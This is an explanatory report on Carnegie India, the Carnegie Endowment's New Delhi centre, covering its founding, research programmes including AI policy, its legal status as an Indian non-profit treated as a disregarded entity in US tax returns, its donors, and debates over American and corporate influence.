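# Carnegie India and the Carnegie Endowment's technology programmes

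## Carnegie India's place in the Carnegie network

Carnegie India is a think tank in New Delhi that opened in April 2016. It is one of the five global centres of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American non-profit based in Washington. The global centres are research centres outside Washington that draw most of their experts from the region they study. Carnegie India has its own director and research programmes and operates through an Indian non-profit company, while a vice president in Washington oversees its work.

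Carnegie India runs the Technology and Society Program in New Delhi, and the Endowment runs the similarly named Technology and International Affairs Program in Washington. Both work on AI and publish on the Endowment's website, but they are separate units with different staff and subjects.

### The Endowment and its plan for a global think tank

Andrew Carnegie created the Endowment in 1910 with $10 million, after selling his steel company to J. P. Morgan. He wanted to "hasten the abolition of war", as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Our Story*. Its people have worked closely with governments ever since. In 1945 James Shotwell of the Endowment persuaded the American delegation to add a human rights commission to the draft UN Charter, and its scholars have studied nuclear weapons since the 1970s. The Endowment now has more than 200 experts and a board led by Jane Hartley, according to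 its *Who We Are*. Its new president is Avril Haines, a former US director of national intelligence, whose term starts on 28 September (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Neither the Endowment nor Carnegie India takes institutional positions on policy, so their papers represent only their authors' views.

For most of its history, the Endowment had little of today's network. In February 2007, its then president, Jessica Mathews, announced that it would become the first multinational "and ultimately global" think tank. The plan added operations in Beijing, Beirut and Brussels to the existing offices in Moscow and Washington (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Donors had already contributed more than $20 million, including $10 million from the Hewlett Foundation and $5 million from the MacArthur Foundation. Mathews argued that a single national outlook was no longer enough in a global market for ideas, and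 that the United States, as the only superpower, badly needed to understand what other countries wanted.

The Endowment modelled its planned new centres on the one in Moscow, which it had run for fourteen years when Shaw (2007) reported on the plan in *Carnegie Endowment Launches Effort To Become First Global Think Tank*. Mathews described the Moscow and Washington offices as "two halves of one whole" and hoped that more centres like Moscow's would improve understanding in both directions. Mathews also hoped they would show on a small scale how the United States ought to deal with the rest of the world, and how to do independent policy research in difficult political conditions. Washington was to remain the hub through which the other offices, such as those in Beirut and Beijing, worked with each other.

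The centres did not all open at once, and two of the five regional operations have since moved:

| Region | First centre | Base in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia and Eurasia | Moscow, 1993 | Berlin |
| Middle East | Beirut, 2006 | Beirut |
| Europe | Brussels, 2007 | Brussels |
| China | Beijing, 2010 | Singapore |
| India | New Delhi, 2016 | New Delhi |

The date for Beijing refers to the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center, although the Endowment had announced operations in the city three years earlier. The Moscow centre closed in 2022 on the Russian government's orders, and the Endowment's Russia specialists now have their centre in Berlin. Carnegie China is based in Singapore. Evan Feigenbaum, the vice president who oversees Carnegie India, also oversees the Singapore office and related work in Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Evan A. Feigenbaum*.

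### How the Delhi centre came about

The 2007 plan did not include India. The first public step towards a centre there came in November 2011, when a delegation from the Endowment met senior Indian officials. The Endowment's chairman, Sir Richard Giordano, led the group, which included Sunil Bharti Mittal, an Endowment trustee and head of the telecoms group Bharti Enterprises. According to domain-b's *Carnegie Endowment to establish South Asia Centre in Delhi* (2011), they met Prime Minister Manmohan Singh, Home Minister P. Chidambaram, Human Resource Development Minister Kapil Sibal and the national security adviser, Shivshankar Menon. The next day's schedule included Arun Jaitley, who led the opposition in the upper house of parliament. The finance minister, Pranab Mukherjee, received the delegation on 9 November, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Delegation Led by Sir Richard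 Giordano, Chairman, Carnegie Endowment for Internetional Peace* (2011). At this stage Mathews said only that the Endowment was "eager to explore" a South Asia centre in Delhi.

Two years later the plan was firmer. In *Recapturing India's Growth Momentum*, a speech at the Endowment in Washington in late 2013, Chidambaram, by then finance minister, said the Endowment was "in the midst of establishing" its centre in New Delhi. He also noted that two Indian industrialists, Mittal and Ratan Tata, now sat on the Endowment's board. According to the speech, the Washington office was already building a research programme on India's political economy and had just launched a project on the 2014 election.

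The Endowment formally announced Carnegie India on 12 January 2016, more than four years after the visit. Mathews and Chidambaram had called it a South Asia centre. It would be the Endowment's "sixth international center", counting Washington as well as Beijing, Beirut, Brussels and Moscow. It was the first new branch since Beijing (Igoe, 2016, *India's newest think tank chief talks global leadership*).

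Local experts were to lead and staff the new centre, as in the other cities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Announcing the Launch of Carnegie India* (2016) presented it as an extension of decades of scholarship on the region, and singled out the work of George Perkovich, then vice president for studies; Ashley Tellis, a senior associate; and Milan Vaishnav, an associate. At least one of the centre's research subjects, political economy, had already been studied at the Endowment in Washington. The founding director, C. Raja Mohan, was an Indian foreign policy analyst who had been a nonresident senior associate of the Endowment since 2012. A committee of Indian and international donors supported the launch.

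Carnegie India opened on 6 April 2016. The day before, the Carnegie Endowment's *Launch of Carnegie India* (2016) described a meeting in New Delhi between Prime Minister Narendra Modi and trustees and staff led by William Burns, who had succeeded Mathews as president. Modi welcomed the centre as a reflection of India's "democratic traditions and liberal thinking"; the Indian government's account, PMIndia's *A delegation from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, includes the same phrase. He hoped the centre would encourage research among young people and strengthen the partnership between India, the United States and the rest of the world. Foreign Secretary Subrahmanyam Jaishankar spoke at the launch, according to Carnegie India (2016). Singh's government and then Modi's, though from rival parties, thus both welcomed the centre.

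### What Carnegie India works on

At the launch, the Endowment named three subjects for the centre: the politics and economics of Indian reform, India's foreign relations and security, and the role of new technology in India and in its relations abroad. A decade later, all three remain as programmes, but the centre now lists technology first instead of last when it describes itself. The Carnegie Endowment's *Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director* (2026) also used the new order, and in it Feigenbaum discussed exporting Indian digital technology before he discussed security.

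The Political Economy Program studies economic and regulatory policy, the design of public institutions, and particular sectors such as finance and land. The Security Studies Program covers India's foreign and defence policy, above all its relations with China, its borders and the Indo-Pacific. Those are the remits that Carnegie India gives. The third programme, Technology and Society, has five areas of work, which Carnegie India's *Technology and Society* sets out in more detail:

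- Data: data governance, privacy, access to data, and the movement of data across borders.
- Strategic technologies: industrial policy for India's emerging semiconductor industry, space policy, export controls, and new defence technologies and their effects.
- Emerging technologies: biosafety and biosecurity, together with AI. The AI work takes in approaches to regulation, ways of getting access to the computing power that AI needs, and military uses of AI.
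- Digital public infrastructure: shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which governments and companies can build services. The programme works on principles for these systems, on ways for countries to build them quickly and on their place in talks between governments. It also works directly with the people who design and build them.
- Strategic partnerships: chiefly TRUST, a technology initiative that India and the United States announced during Modi's visit to Washington in February 2025. TRUST built on an earlier initiative on critical and emerging technologies that dated from 2023. The programme is also starting work on the Trade and Technology Council between India and the European Union.

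Formally, AI is part of one of the programme's five areas, but it is relevant to several of them because semiconductors, data rules and the partnership with the United States all affect what AI India can build and buy. Three of the eight people on the programme's team, Nidhi Singh, Shruti Mittal and Adarsh Ranjan, have AI in their short research descriptions. A fourth, Charukeshi Bhatt, studies emerging technologies and international security. R. K. Misra, a nonresident scholar in Bengaluru, drives the programme and deals with technology innovators and policymakers. Carnegie India also presents its main annual conference, the Global Technology Summit, as part of this work.

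The programme has a working group on technology cooperation between India and the United States. The group's members all come from Carnegie India, and its subjects include defence, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, energy and space.

### The programmes in Washington

Three programmes in Washington overlap with Carnegie India's work. The largest in technology is the Technology and International Affairs Program, which focuses on the governance problems and large-scale risks of new technologies. It covers AI, the information environment (how information spreads and how people manipulate it), cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program* explains that the staff chose these areas because they saw them as central to world affairs, open to influence by policy, and short of good independent analysis. Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson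 co-direct the programme under Corey Hinderstein, a vice president who also oversees the Endowment's nuclear and climate programmes.

The Carnegie Endowment's technology programme covers AI more extensively than Carnegie India does. *Technology and International Affairs* divides the Endowment's AI work into three strands. The first covers geopolitics and international security, in particular the dangers of a race towards advanced AI. Scott Singer, for example, co-directs a China AI Initiative and studies dialogue between the United States and China and their approaches to AI safety. Sam Winter-Levy works on the geopolitics of AI and national security. The second covers economics and development, including how low- and middle-income countries can adopt AI. The third, which has its own page, *AI x Governance*, covers building institutions for AI at the international, national and subnational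 levels.

The development strand comes closest to Carnegie India's interests, and computing, security and regulation appear on both agendas. However, the two programmes' team lists have no name in common. The Washington programme lists a fellow from the Endowment's Africa Program, Jane Munga, so its list is open to people from other units, but nobody on it has a Carnegie India title. The Washington programme also answers to a different vice president, Hinderstein, while the New Delhi centre answers to Feigenbaum. The two programmes may still run joint projects, but "Carnegie's technology programme" is ambiguous, and a statement about the staff or agenda of one cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

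In public listings, Carnegie India is linked to the Carnegie Endowment's work in Washington more through the study of South Asia than through technology. The Endowment's South Asia Program studies the region's security, economy and politics and American policy towards it. Vaishnav, one of the three scholars whose work the Delhi centre was to build on, became the programme's director in 2017 (Carnegie Endowment, *Carnegie Names New Director for South Asia Program*, 2017) and still holds the post. The programme houses an initiative on relations between the United States and India, a project on the Indian diaspora, and *Grand Tamasha*, a weekly podcast that Vaishnav hosts and the Endowment produces with the *Hindustan Times*. At the start of 2026, the Endowment's *South Asia* listed Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, and Vijay Gokhale, a nonresident senior fellow there, among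 its experts. The Endowment had also filed the 2016 launch event in New Delhi under this programme.

The Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program overlaps less obviously with Carnegie India. Most of its work concerns democratic decline, conflict and political polarisation, but its remit also includes uses of new technology that support democracy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Democracy, Conflict, and Governance*. Its director, Steve Feldstein, has written on military AI and on how AI is changing political repression, and has published an index of the global spread of AI surveillance, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Steve Feldstein*.

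The programme also runs the Digital Democracy Network, a group of researchers and activists from many countries who write about technology and politics. They write about India often enough to cause confusion about which Carnegie programme produced what. In 2024 the network published a comparison of government influence over political content on social media in India and Thailand (Carnegie Endowment, *Digital Democracy Network*). An essay on "sovereign AI", a country's ability to develop and govern AI with its own infrastructure, data and talent, followed in 2026. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) examined a February 2026 agreement to build a large AI supercomputer in India with money from the United Arab Emirates and American chips, under Indian rules that require the data to stay in the country. Joshi concluded that full sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries,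 and that they would do better to manage their dependence on others than to settle for reliance on the United States or China. Although the essay is about Indian AI policy, it came from the democracy programme in Washington rather than from either of Carnegie's two technology programmes.

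## Who controls Carnegie India

The Endowment controls Carnegie India, which operates through an Indian company with its own directors. That company is a separate organisation under Indian company law but part of the Endowment under American tax law. Both can be true because a company can be legally separate from the organisation that chooses its directors.

### An Indian company in an American tax return

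The company, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace India, dates from 12 November 2013, more than two years before the centre opened. Tofler's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace India*, a commercial copy of Indian company records, describes it as a non-profit limited by guarantee, with no share capital. Give's *Carnegie Endowment For International Peace India*, an entry in a directory of Indian charities, lists it under Section 8, which covers non-profits in Indian company law. Some older statements refer instead to Section 25, the equivalent in the earlier act.

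The company's two directors are Alok Kumar, who joined the board in September 2017, and Anu Singh, who joined in 2020. The latest annual general meeting in Tofler's record was in September 2022, and the latest accounts are for the year to March 2022. Paperli's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace India*, updated in August 2025, lists the company as active with the same two directors. It also describes the company as limited by shares, which is probably a mistake, since both records put its share capital at zero.

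Kumar and Singh are directors in the company-law sense, with legal responsibility for the company, but they do not run the research centre. The centre's head has the title "director of Carnegie India". Rudra Chaudhuri held that title in August 2025, but the company's list of directors did not include him.

The American description comes from Form 990, the public return that US non-profits file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its Schedule R covers related organisations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Schedule R (Form 990)* (2022), for tax year 2021, lists the Indian company as a "disregarded entity", which means that US tax law treats it as part of its owner. The same line gives India as the company's legal domicile and the Endowment as its "direct controlling entity". The Endowment reported the same status for 2019, and in both years it also listed its Brussels foundation as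 a disregarded entity.

The company is "disregarded" only for tax purposes. Kawecki and Friedlander explained in an IRS announcement that the operations of such an entity count as "a branch or division of the owner". The company still exists, and its tax status does not place its internal affairs under American law. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024) define an entity's legal domicile as the place whose law governs its internal affairs. The Endowment listed India as the company's legal domicile, acknowledging that Indian law governs the company.

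The same activity therefore appears in two sets of accounts. The company has to keep its own books in India. The Endowment must also include the company's activities in its American return, because the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* require a non-profit to report everything done by a disregarded entity of which it is the sole member. The Endowment still seems to do so, since its return for the year to June 2025, as extracted in Siviq's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, counts one office and 33 employees in South Asia among its own operations abroad. Schedule R's section on dealings between related organisations leaves out disregarded entities, so payments from Washington to New Delhi would not appear there.

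Liability depends mostly on the company's status under Indian law. Members of a company limited by guarantee promise a fixed sum towards its debts if it closes, and normally owe nothing more, so someone with a claim against the Indian company would usually have to pursue the company itself. The American tax classification does not by itself make the Endowment responsible for the company's debts, although a separate contract or guarantee could.

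The company's directors formally take its decisions, so the power to choose them matters most. Under the IRS's general definition, an organisation controls a non-profit if it can appoint or remove most of the directors, or if most of them are the organisation's own trustees, officers, employees or agents. The Endowment's return does not show which of these applies to Kumar and Singh. In practice the difference may be small, because an owner can replace directors it disagrees with, and directors who work for the owner already answer to it.

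### How the centre gets its director

The two most recent appointments are documented differently. In July 2018, the Carnegie Endowment announced in its own name that Rudra Chaudhuri would succeed C. Raja Mohan as director of Carnegie India (*Rudra Chaudhuri Named Next Director of Carnegie India*, 2018). The Endowment's president, William Burns, welcomed Chaudhuri "to Carnegie", and the release did not mention the Indian company.

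By contrast, the Indian company announced on 3 February 2026 that Anit Mukherjee would be the next director. Mukherjee is a former Indian army officer who wrote *The Absent Dialogue*, a book on relations between India's politicians, bureaucrats and armed forces. Like Chaudhuri, he came from King's College London. The Carnegie Endowment's release began with his statement, followed by endorsements from its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Evan Feigenbaum, the vice president who oversees the centre. In 2018, Burns's statement had come before Chaudhuri's.

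The change may mean that the company now has a larger role in choosing the centre's head. It may also just be more careful wording that names the company because it is the legal body in India. Neither release states who drew up a shortlist or made the final choice. The 2026 release still appeared on the Endowment's website with an Endowment press contact, and in it Feigenbaum called Mukherjee the right person to lead "our outstanding team". The company probably could not have appointed someone the Endowment opposed, given the Endowment's legal control.

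The centre appears to have more freedom over junior posts. It announced four new researchers in its own name, from New Delhi, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie India Announces New Hires* (2019). However, its head is also part of the Endowment's management. The Carnegie Endowment's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists Chaudhuri among the centre directors, alongside Rosa Balfour of Carnegie Europe.

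Mukherjee was not due to start until July 2026, which left a gap of several months. Arun K. Singh, a former Indian ambassador to the United States and France, was to take "a leadership role" in the meantime. Singh was not called acting director in the release, so that title may overstate his position.

The Endowment's leadership in Washington also changed that year. On 15 January, less than three weeks before the announcement about Mukherjee, Cuéllar said he would step down in July to return to Stanford University, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). On 11 June the Endowment named Avril Haines as his successor. Mukherjee was due to arrive in July, the month Cuéllar left and more than two months before Haines, with Feigenbaum providing continuity.

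### The trustees and the shared imprint

The Endowment's board of trustees appoints its president, so it is the highest authority over the whole network. The return for the year to June 2025 lists 31 voting members. Jane Hartley, a former American diplomat, became chair that June, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and led the search for Cuéllar's successor.

Indian business leaders have sat on the Carnegie Endowment's board since before the New Delhi centre existed. Sunil Bharti Mittal was a trustee by 2011. Ratan Tata, who ran the Tata Group's holding company until the end of 2012, joined in September 2013 (Carnegie Endowment, *Ratan N. Tata Joins Carnegie Board of Trustees*, 2013). The Indian company registered eight weeks later. The industrialist C. K. Birla joined in June 2019 (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). The Endowment's tax return for the year to June 2024 still lists him as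 a trustee (ProPublica, *Carnegie Endowment For International Peace*).

Sarkar (2017), in *Carnegie Endowment in India*, an investigation for the Indian news site The Wire, reported that Burns thanked Mittal and Tata at the launch for their drive in bringing the Endowment to India. Mittal said there that establishing the centre had been his personal mission. Indian backers therefore had a say in whether the centre would exist, partly through their seats on the Endowment's board in Washington. But a few seats on a board of about thirty do not give them control of the Endowment.

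Carnegie India's web pages also name only the Endowment as copyright holder, even where the contact address is in New Delhi. Readers cannot tell from the imprint "Carnegie" alone which office produced a paper.

Carnegie India and the Carnegie Endowment both follow a rule against taking institutional positions. Their scholars therefore have no official line to defend, and it is misleading to write that "Carnegie India believes" something because one of its scholars argued it. The rule does not determine who chooses the research subjects or hires the scholars. Carnegie India's appeal for donations links its independence in choosing topics to permanent funding, which suggests that it sees money as one possible constraint.

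### The charge of American influence

Critics objected to the centre almost as soon as it opened. In a 2016 column for the Indian magazine Open, the security scholar Bharat Karnad predicted that advice from Carnegie and the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank with a Delhi office, would match American interests. He pointed to Mittal's remark at the launch, "We have put out our flag here", and compared the centre's Indian donors to the bankers who had financed the East India Company.

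Karnad criticised Mohan, then the centre's director, for wanting India to join the "political West", but also for wanting it to join China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The second position fits poorly with the claim that the centre is a channel for American policy.

The Wire's investigation made a broader case the following year. Inderjeet Parmar, who has written a book on American foundations and US power, told Sarkar that American institutions had long pursued a strategy of exporting themselves, especially to China. Parmar argued that in India they try to "influence and socialise the Indian elite" into an international order that the United States promotes. By the elite, Parmar meant academics, former senior officials, business leaders and the media.

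Sarkar connected this argument to the Endowment's 2007 global plan. Mathews had defended expansion as the best way to advance core American interests and had called deep engagement "an essential strategy for managing dominance". Sarkar concluded that the centres abroad helped to preserve American leadership by finding out and shaping what countries such as India wanted. Sarkar did not think the centres served only American interests, since Indian companies would then have had little reason to fund them. In Sarkar's account, Carnegie India represented interests that wealthy Indian and American businesses shared.

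Carnegie rejected the charge. At the launch, its management had said it was less interested in passing on directives from Washington than "in bringing international perspectives to bear in Washington". Shivnath Thukral, the centre's managing director, replied to Sarkar that the centre was a registered Indian company subject to Indian law. He also said that Carnegie's scholars never submit their work to donors for approval. Part of this exchange concerned Tata, Lockheed Martin and fighter aircraft, and so relates to funding.

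Neither side fully answers the other's main argument. Parmar described people slowly coming to share assumptions by attending the same events and reading the same papers. That could happen without orders from Washington, so Carnegie's denial that it passes on directives does not rebut his argument. The company's Indian registration does not rebut it either, because the Endowment controls the company. Mathews's words show why an American president of the Endowment wanted foreign centres in 2007, but they are weak evidence of what Indian scholars wrote in New Delhi a decade later. Sarkar's main example, the fighter aircraft, also concerned Ashley Tellis, who held a post at the Endowment in Washington.

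Burns, one of the Endowment's presidents, had been a senior State Department official and had worked on the civil nuclear agreement between the United States and India. Haines, another president, was deputy director of the CIA before becoming director of national intelligence, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Critics can fairly say that people close to the American government lead the body that controls Carnegie India, but this does not show that the government directs the centre's research.

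The legal structure gives the Endowment the means to steer the centre, mainly through appointments, but does not show whether the Endowment uses them to favour American policy. Better evidence would be papers that Washington had blocked or rewritten, or a consistent match between the centre's recommendations and American positions on subjects where India and the United States disagree. Sarkar and Karnad gave no example of a blocked paper and did not make this comparison systematically. Their criticism is plausible as an account of the Endowment's motives and social connections, but they did not establish that Carnegie India's scholars follow an American line.

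### The host government's power

The Endowment's control of a centre also depends on the host country's government. The Russian government closed the Endowment's Moscow centre in 2022, after almost three decades. The Endowment attributes the closure to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It could still continue its research on Russia from Berlin.

The same limit applies in New Delhi. Carnegie India needs a company that Indian law recognises, and India's rules on foreign funding affect what money that company may receive. India's governments have been much friendlier than Russia's so far, but a future government that objected to the centre could restrict or close it without controlling the Endowment's board. The centre's managers therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with Indian officials. That pressure does not appear in the American tax return, and it could conflict with any pressure from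 Washington.

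## Who pays for Carnegie India

Carnegie India's named donors are mostly Indian business people and the Indian arms of foreign technology companies. India's foreign ministry also contributes. The Endowment in Washington probably pays some of the centre's costs, but its published accounts do not show how much.

### The named donors

The donors behind the 2016 launch formed a Founders Committee. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Annual Report* (2024) calls Ratan Tata, who died that October, a "founding donor". The Endowment publishes a list of donors each year, grouped by size of gift. In the year to June 2024, 18 of them gave money for Carnegie India:

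| Size of gift | Donors to Carnegie India |
| --- | --- |
| $250,000–$549,999 | Tata Education and Development Trust |
| $100,000–$249,999 | C. K. Birla, Sunil Bharti Mittal, Sunil Kant Munjal |
| $25,000–$99,999 | Indian arms of Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce; Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw; Nandan Nilekani; Ministry of External Affairs |
| $5,000–$24,999 | Two Amazon companies; Indian arms of LinkedIn, Qualcomm, SAP and Walmart; Shriram Value Services |

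The bands add up to between $760,000 and about $2.2 million. The ten technology companies together gave between $130,000 and $550,000. The companies provided less than half of the money, even if all ten gave the most their bands allow and everyone else gave the least. Tata's trust and the three industrialists in the second row together gave at least $550,000. The Endowment has since published a report for 2025, so these bands are not the newest.

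Every donor in the table is an Indian individual, an organisation in India or the Indian government. Most of the Endowment's other centres rely much more on Western foundations. For example, Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate foundation that Andrew Carnegie also created, has repeatedly given core support to the centres for the Middle East, Russia and China. The Corporation lists no grants specifically for Carnegie India from 2019 to mid-2026, although a general grant to the Endowment in December 2019 could have helped to fund the centre.

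Some large donors also help govern the Endowment. Munjal, who chairs the Indian company Hero Enterprise, has sat on the Endowment's board, as have Birla, Mittal and Tata. Trustees must declare their outside affiliations and cannot vote on a transaction in which they have a conflict, according to the tax return extracted by Siviq. That rule covers transactions, but a donor on the board still helps choose the Endowment's president.

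The Technology and Society Program publishes its own list of supporters, without amounts or dates. Carnegie India currently names 21:

- Tata Trusts and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the group's software company.
- The Indian arms of Meta, WhatsApp, Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Amazon, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, SAP, Intel, Qualcomm and Walmart.
- Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, her biotechnology company Biocon, and Biocon's subsidiary Syngene.
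- Nilekani Philanthropies and Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys.
- The payments company BillDesk and the National Payments Corporation of India.

The list has fewer separate donors than names. Meta owns WhatsApp, Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and Amazon appears twice, so the 12 foreign-owned companies belong to nine groups. Counting the Tata and Biocon names once each leaves 15 separate donors. An earlier version of the list from Carnegie India had the same names except TCS, so the programme's support has been fairly stable.

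Several of these donors have a direct interest in digital public infrastructure, which the programme studies and promotes. The National Payments Corporation runs India's main instant payment system, and Nilekani led the creation of the national digital identity system. His wife's foundation, Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, also lists the Indian company on its website and describes the company's work as advancing this kind of infrastructure. The donors' interest is easy to miss because discussion of the programme's funding tends to focus on American technology companies.

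### The ministry's money

India's Ministry of External Affairs supports and co-hosts the Global Technology Summit. The ministry gave the Endowment between $25,000 and $99,999 in the year to June 2024, according to the Endowment's donor list. The gift was most likely for the summit, though the list does not link the two.

The sum is small, and the ministry's role in hosting the summit is probably worth more to Carnegie India. A foreign ministry can bring in ministers and officials from other countries, and their presence gives companies a reason to sponsor the event. The ministry's role also makes Carnegie India dependent on the goodwill of a ministry whose policies its scholars study.

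The Endowment accepts government money only from "liberal democracies with aligned interests". It cites the Economist and Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, as judges of which countries qualify. Freedom House lowered India's rating from "free" to "partly free" in 2021. The Endowment still accepted the ministry's money three years later, so it must apply the rule with some flexibility.

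### What the accounts show

Schedule R of the Endowment's tax return, *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships*, also gives the Indian company's income and assets. The figures for the year to June 2019 come from that schedule (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2019), and those for the year to June 2022 come from the one filed in 2022. The Endowment's own totals come from ProPublica's collection of its returns.

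| | Year to June 2019 | Year to June 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indian company's income | $1,236,070 | $796,888 |
| Indian company's assets | $6,095,952 | $5,943,527 |
| Endowment's revenue | $51,263,416 | $75,940,491 |
| Endowment's assets | $389,230,069 | $521,567,655 |

The Indian company's income fell by more than a third, and its share of the Endowment's revenue fell from 2.4% to 1.0%. Part of the drop in share comes from the Endowment's investments, because asset sales made up half of its revenue in the later year and have little to do with how much its centres raise. As a percentage of the donations the Endowment received, the company's income fell from 5.2% to 2.4%. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and the second was during the pandemic.

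The company's assets hardly changed. In the later year they were nearly $6 million, more than seven times its income. The schedule does not break them down, but a reserve of that size would let the centre survive a few poor years of fundraising.

The company's income can include gifts from Indian donors and interest on savings. Money from the Endowment does not have to appear as income, because the company is a disregarded entity and the transfer stays within a single taxpayer. The income figure therefore does not show how much the Endowment sends to the company.

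Schedule F, the part of the return that covers activities abroad, also does not clearly show the transfer. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Schedule F (Form 990)* for the year to June 2020 lists no grant to an organisation in India. The only large grant to a foreign organisation was $200,000 for the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center in Beijing, a partnership with a Chinese university. Carnegie India may still have received money, because an organisation paying for its own branch would normally record an expense instead of a grant.

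Schedule F is more useful for finding the Endowment's spending by region. In the year to June 2025, the latest available, the Endowment spent $1,286,410 on programmes in South Asia and $675,823 on its office there, according to Siviq's extract. Together, these made up $1.96 million, or 3.5%, of its $55.8 million in expenses. Its revenue was $57.6 million. The office costs must be for New Delhi, the Endowment's only office in the region, but some of the programme spending may have been elsewhere in South Asia.

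The Delhi centre is cheap to run by the Endowment's standards. It had 33 employees, almost as many as the 35 in the Middle East, where the Endowment spent $3.3 million. The Endowment spent $2.4 million on the Technology and International Affairs Program in Washington, more than it spent in South Asia on all of Carnegie India's subjects.

Based on these figures, gifts for Carnegie India in the year to June 2024 would have covered between roughly two-fifths and all of the following year's spending in South Asia. General funds from Washington or the Indian company's savings could have made up any shortfall. The range is too wide to determine whether gifts for the centre cover its costs. Accounts filed in India would be a better source than American returns.

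### Indian rules on foreign money

The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010, or FCRA, limits what the Carnegie Endowment in Washington can send to Carnegie India. An Indian non-profit must register under the act or get prior approval before accepting foreign money, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Organisations involved in political activities cannot accept such money. The government should decide on applications within three months but often takes longer, and it can later suspend or cancel a registration.

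The Endowment is a foreign source under Indian law, even though American tax law treats the Indian company as part of it. FCRA also counts an Indian company as a foreign source if foreigners hold more than half of its share capital. In 2016 parliament exempted companies whose foreign ownership stays within India's limits on foreign investment in their industry, and backdated the exemption to 2010. Those limits permit full foreign ownership in most of the technology sector, so Google India can usually give to an Indian non-profit as a domestic donor. Donations from its American parent would be subject to FCRA.

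Indian donors also have a tax reason to give to the company in New Delhi, because gifts to it qualify for relief under Section 80G of India's Income Tax Act. Carnegie India's appeal for donations mentions this relief but not an FCRA registration, so it is unclear from the appeal whether the company has one. The Home Ministry, which administers the FCRA, would know.

If the company has neither registration nor prior approval, the Endowment cannot legally give it grants. It could still pay the company for services, because the act does not count fees earned in the ordinary course of business as contributions. The all-Indian list of donors is consistent with the centre taking no foreign contributions, but also with it receiving money from the Endowment in Washington, which would not appear on a list of its own outside donors.

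On 22 June 2026 the Home Ministry tightened the regulations for organisations that have FCRA registration or prior permission, or that want to renew a registration. The changes limit where these organisations can work and what they can do, restrict the involvement of foreign nationals, and expose senior staff to more liability. They also add reporting duties and spending thresholds. ICNL considers the changes highly controlling and expects smaller groups to suffer most.

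A bill introduced in March 2026 would go further by giving a government-appointed authority provisional control of everything an organisation had bought with foreign money if its registration lapsed or the government suspended or cancelled it. The authority could keep those assets permanently if the organisation did not regain its registration in time, and could sell them for the benefit of the treasury. ICNL notes that the bill would also cover assets bought only partly with foreign money.

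After protests from opposition parties, civil society and religious groups, the government postponed debate on the bill in April. On 12 August, Parliament sent it to a 31-member joint committee led by Sanjay Jaiswal, which was still considering it in late October. ICNL expected a report during the winter session. Opposition members objected that the state could take property without a prior hearing or a court ruling. The Home Ministry defended the bill on grounds of transparency and national security.

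The bill matters to Carnegie India only if the Indian company has an FCRA registration. If it does, a dispute over that registration could put the company's reserves at risk, because it might lose property as well as future income.

### Tata and the fighter aircraft

The best-known dispute over donors concerned the F-16 fighter, which the American company Lockheed Martin wanted to sell to India. Tata, a Carnegie donor, was Lockheed's partner in a plan to build the aircraft there. In the 2017 investigation for The Wire, Sarkar suggested that Ashley Tellis, a scholar at the Endowment in Washington who had argued for the F-16, may have had a conflict of interest.

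The Endowment's tax returns give some support to the concern about appearances. They list Tellis as a senior associate in the year to June 2017 and as the "Tata Chair for Strategic Affairs" a year later. He still had that title in the return for the year to June 2025. The Endowment paid his salary, but his post was named after Tata, a group with a commercial interest in a subject he wrote about.

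Influence is harder to prove, because Tellis had supported closer defence ties between India and the United States for years and might well have favoured an American fighter without any gift from Tata. Shivnath Thukral replied for Carnegie India that scholars never submit their work to donors for approval, but this addresses only one way a donor could have influenced Tellis. A company can also fund a scholar who already believes the argument it wants made, and then it has no need to approve a draft. Tata's gifts create a conflict of interest, which is a reason to disclose them next to the argument, but they are not evidence that Tellis changed his mind for money.

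### AI companies as donors

A similar problem arises for Carnegie India's work on AI, but with more donors. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon develop AI models, and all but Meta also rent out computing power on a large scale. Intel and Qualcomm make chips. Indian decisions on subjects the programme covers, such as AI regulation and access to computing power, could affect these companies' earnings there.

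According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Support Carnegie*, donors cannot approve drafts, choose who takes part in a project, or have "any influence over the findings and recommendations". The Endowment also refuses gifts that are conditional on something in return, including anything that looks like a fee for a service. Donors can stay anonymous only in rare cases and with the board's approval.

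These rules protect individual papers better than they protect the research agenda. Carnegie India invites donations for particular projects and gives data privacy and encryption as examples. WhatsApp, which runs an encrypted messaging service, is one of the programme's supporters. A donor could follow every rule and still affect which questions scholars have the time and money to study. Scholars who know a programme needs its donors to renew their support may also avoid certain conclusions without anyone asking them to.

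The programme has published ideas that its donors would probably dislike. One article on the earlier version of its page proposed that India lead a debate on rewarding people for the data that large technology companies use, and another called for more accountability from those companies. These articles count against the idea that the donors simply buy favourable research, though two articles do not rule out subtler influence.

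Readers could judge a paper more easily if it named the donors behind that project. Under the Endowment's policy, papers "may" acknowledge these donors but do not have to. Readers can therefore often learn no more than the programme's list of 21 supporters, which omits amounts and so gives Google the same prominence as a much smaller donor.

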